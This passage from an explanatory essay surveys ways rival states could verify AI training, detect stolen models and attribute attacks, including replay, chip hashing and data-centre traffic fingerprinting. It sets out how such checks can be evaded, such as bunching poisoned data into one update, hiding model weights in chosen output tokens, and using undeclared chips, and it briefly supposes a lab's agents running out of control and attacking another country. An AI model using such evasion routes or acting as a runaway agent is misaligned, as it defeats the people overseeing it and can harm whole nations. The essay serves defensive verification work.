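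Rival states may not have matching chips, especially under export controls. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can replay any training step exactly, even on a home computer with a different kind of chip. Training was about five times slower than with ordinary software. *Hawkeye* (2026) instead reproduces the rounding of Nvidia's chips on an ordinary processor.

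*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the system with the lowest overhead for large models. The system takes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random 1 percent of updates. For a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system almost always detected undeclared data when there was enough of it to poison a model.

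That result depends on how the cheater spreads the data. In the tests, the undeclared data was scattered evenly through training. If 250 poisoned documents go into 250 different updates, replaying 1 percent of updates has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. If they all go into the same update, the chance is 1 percent. They would easily fit in one update, since Open-1B read 4.7 million tokens in each, although nobody knows whether a backdoor planted so abruptly would last. The system also relies on a disguised program running on the developer's machines, and assumes that the developer can't forge its results. That assumption may be reasonable for an academic leaderboard, which is what Liu and Sharma built, but an intelligence agency might well be able to forge the results.

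If these methods slowed a frontier model's training by the same proportion, a 90-day run would take 107 days with Liu and Sharma's system, up to 135 with Xia and colleagues', and about 450 with Donaghy and colleagues'. No lab in a race would accept a 450-day run. Nobody has tried any of these methods at that scale.

### Chips that keep records

Replay covers only the training that a developer declares. To find undeclared training, Shavit proposed having each chip's built-in software hash the weights in its memory at random moments and store the result. Inspectors would later visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes and ask the owner for the training history behind each hash. Attestation would show whether the chip was running the approved software.

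Shavit calculated that about 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide and have a 90 percent chance of detecting a very large training run within 30 days of its end. Shavit assumed that each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year and that every chip had the right software. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

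Attestation is weak against a state that owns the chips, because someone with unlimited physical access can usually defeat it. Shavit expects most such attacks to leave damage an inspector could see. China would also have to trust software on American-designed chips, and the United States would have to trust Chinese ones, though either might suspect the manufacturer of including a secret way to turn off the records. *OVIG* (2026), another proposal for checking training, calls hardware attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary".

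### Watching what leaves a data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device meant to work without a chip that both sides trust. It would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and hash everything that passes. The inspector would receive only the hashes. Glass splitters would copy the light in the cables so that each side could watch what the other's equipment was sending.

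Later, the inspector would pick some hashes and ask the developer to produce the matching traffic in a secure facility, where a computer would repeat the computation. If the developer had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of them, however much traffic there was.

Someone who controls the server could still hide a message in the model's answers. A language model chooses each word partly at random, so they could instead choose words that encode the message, such as a piece of the model's weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes fixing the random numbers in advance so that the inspector can recompute which words the declared model should have chosen. A mismatch could mean that the answer contains a hidden message or that a different model wrote it.

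According to Cankaya and colleagues, this check cuts the space for hidden messages by a factor of more than 200, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. About a tenth of a bit per token remains, because the check still allows some mismatches caused by small rounding differences. This would leak very little in one conversation but a lot across a whole data centre. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, a thief who controlled all the answers could send out a terabyte in under three days. The 144-gigabyte compressed model in the earlier example would take about eight hours.

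Exact replay would close most of this gap, which is one reason the work on rounding matters. The device exists only as a design, and it would work only if the data centre had no other connection to the outside. Somebody would have to guard the building to make sure of that.

### Looking for a stolen copy

Training records could help a developer wrongly accused of stealing a model. Researchers first developed replay methods partly to settle who owned a model, since only the real owner can show how it was trained. A thief might try to invent a training history that begins with the stolen weights, but Choi and colleagues' scheme guards against this by having the data determine the starting weights. The two sides could also compare their models' weights for signs of a shared origin, using a secure facility so that neither saw the other's weights.

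This clears only the model that the accused developer chooses to show. Its government could be running the stolen one somewhere else. If the stolen copy runs on 16 chips that keep the records Shavit proposed, and inspectors check 5 percent of all chips at random, they have about a 56 percent chance of checking at least one of the 16. A sensible thief would therefore use chips that the inspectors don't know about. Shavit accepts that people can copy finished weights undetectably and may be able to run them on consumer hardware.

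The careful thief described earlier, who uses a stolen model to train a fresh one, would also be hard to catch. The new model would have a genuine training history. Its training data would include much text written by the stolen model, but inspectors could not tell from a hash who wrote the text. If they asked where it came from, the developer could falsely name a model that anyone can download.

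### Finding out who ordered an attack

Traffic records could occasionally help clear a suspect. If a government accused a lab's AI agents of an attack, the lab could open its records from the hours of the attack and show that the agents had sent nothing to the victim. But a state planning an attack would not use a data centre that foreign inspectors were watching.

Cankaya and colleagues draw on three broad surveys of AI verification, which are mainly about limits on AI development. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI published one in 2024, and the other two came out in July 2025. In one of these, Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought that even states that deeply distrust each other could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative new technology. In the other, Mauricio Baker and colleagues, several of them at RAND, described six largely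 independent methods. Three use chips or devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Only the methods that rely on people could plausibly reveal an order to attack, and an intelligence officer who told foreign inspectors about an operation would risk a long prison sentence.

States would therefore have to rely on investigation after an attack. *Stateless Attribution* (RAND, 2017) proposed an independent international consortium to investigate major cyberattacks and publish its findings. Its members would be technical and policy experts, and governments would have no formal role, so that nobody could dismiss its conclusions as one state's propaganda. But governments might not share intercepted communications with the consortium, so it could probably identify the hacking group behind a theft more often than it could identify who ordered the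 theft.

Chemical weapons offer a partial precedent. In 2018, despite Russia's objections, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) assigned it to identify who had used such weapons in Syria. In 2020, its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. They had samples, munition fragments and witnesses, whereas an investigator of a poisoned model may have only text from an abandoned web page.

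A joint investigation could work better when the suspected state is innocent and wants to prove it. In the Hugging Face case, the victim learned who was responsible only because OpenAI searched its own records. Two governments could agree in advance to search for specified kinds of evidence after a serious incident and exchange what they find. A guilty government could hide or alter its records, but refusing to take part would at least look suspicious.

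A hotline is easier to set up and does not require either side to open its records. The United States and Russia agreed on one for cyber incidents in 2013, and the United States used an existing nuclear-risk channel in October 2016 to warn Russia about election interference. Neither side can tell from a call whether a denial is true. A hotline is most useful for accidents. For instance, if a lab lost control of its agents, its government could warn the country they were attacking before that country retaliated.

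States could also promise not to tamper with certain models, most obviously those that help to warn of a nuclear attack, because a false warning could be disastrous for both sides. Neither could verify the promise directly, though each could keep checking its own models and raise any sign of tampering. The promise could name a purpose, such as nuclear warning, without listing the models, to avoid pointing spies to the most valuable targets.

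### Why states might refuse

Secrecy is a serious obstacle, because Choi and colleagues' method requires the developer to give the inspector its data, weights and code, all of which a spy would want. The researchers suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, so that the inspector never takes the material away.

Rival states could also use zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that each step of training used the declared data and weights, and proofs that take less computation and establish a single fact, such as how well the finished model performs on a test. Proving every step is still far too slow for frontier models. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs up to a second per update for a model with 10 million weights,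 and a model with a trillion weights is 100,000 times larger.

Inspectors might also be spies. Someone who walks through a data centre can learn its layout and who supplies its equipment, which would help a saboteur. Shavit suggests removing any storage from the selected chips and moving them to a neutral site, so that inspectors need not enter the data centre. This helps, but a shared facility that handles both countries' models would be an attractive target for theft. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also warns that people could misuse verification tools, and that published research might show cheats what to avoid.

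Smuggled chips are a bigger problem for finding stolen models than for limiting training, because a state would need to hide thousands of chips to train a frontier model in secret but only two servers to run a stolen one. Shavit proposes to counter smuggling by tracking chips from the few factories that make the most advanced ones, but hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use by 2023, many without the security features his plan needs. The agreement would also have to count chips across companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a training run between several providers to splitting a bank transfer to stay below the reporting limit.

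Preparation would take time, since much of the equipment does not exist and the methods for replaying training have worked only on small models. Cankaya and colleagues think that a few engineers could build a demonstration of their device in months, but the device would need much more testing before two hostile states would trust it. Some of the work would be useful even without an agreement. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth among priorities for AI security, and tamper-proof hardware for storing weights eighth.

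*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that an agreement needs rules and an institution to enforce them as well as technical checks. The IAEA can inspect states only with their consent and can't punish them on its own authority, and an AI inspectorate would probably have the same limits. "Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute" mentions a looser model, the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance. A similar body for AI would be quicker to set up because it would not need a formal treaty.

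### How far the United States and China have got

The United States and China have discussed AI but not publicly agreed to any inspection of each other's models. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI's risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check this. At the Chengdu talks in July 2026, China made no concrete commitment even on distillation.

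Nuclear arms control has also weakened. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. They say AI would be harder to negotiate about, because private companies lead its development and the technology may change before diplomats reach an agreement. They see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which are meant to reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. For AI tampering, these could include a hotline and an agreement to report runaway agents. Neither would require a government to reveal a model's weights or admit to spying.
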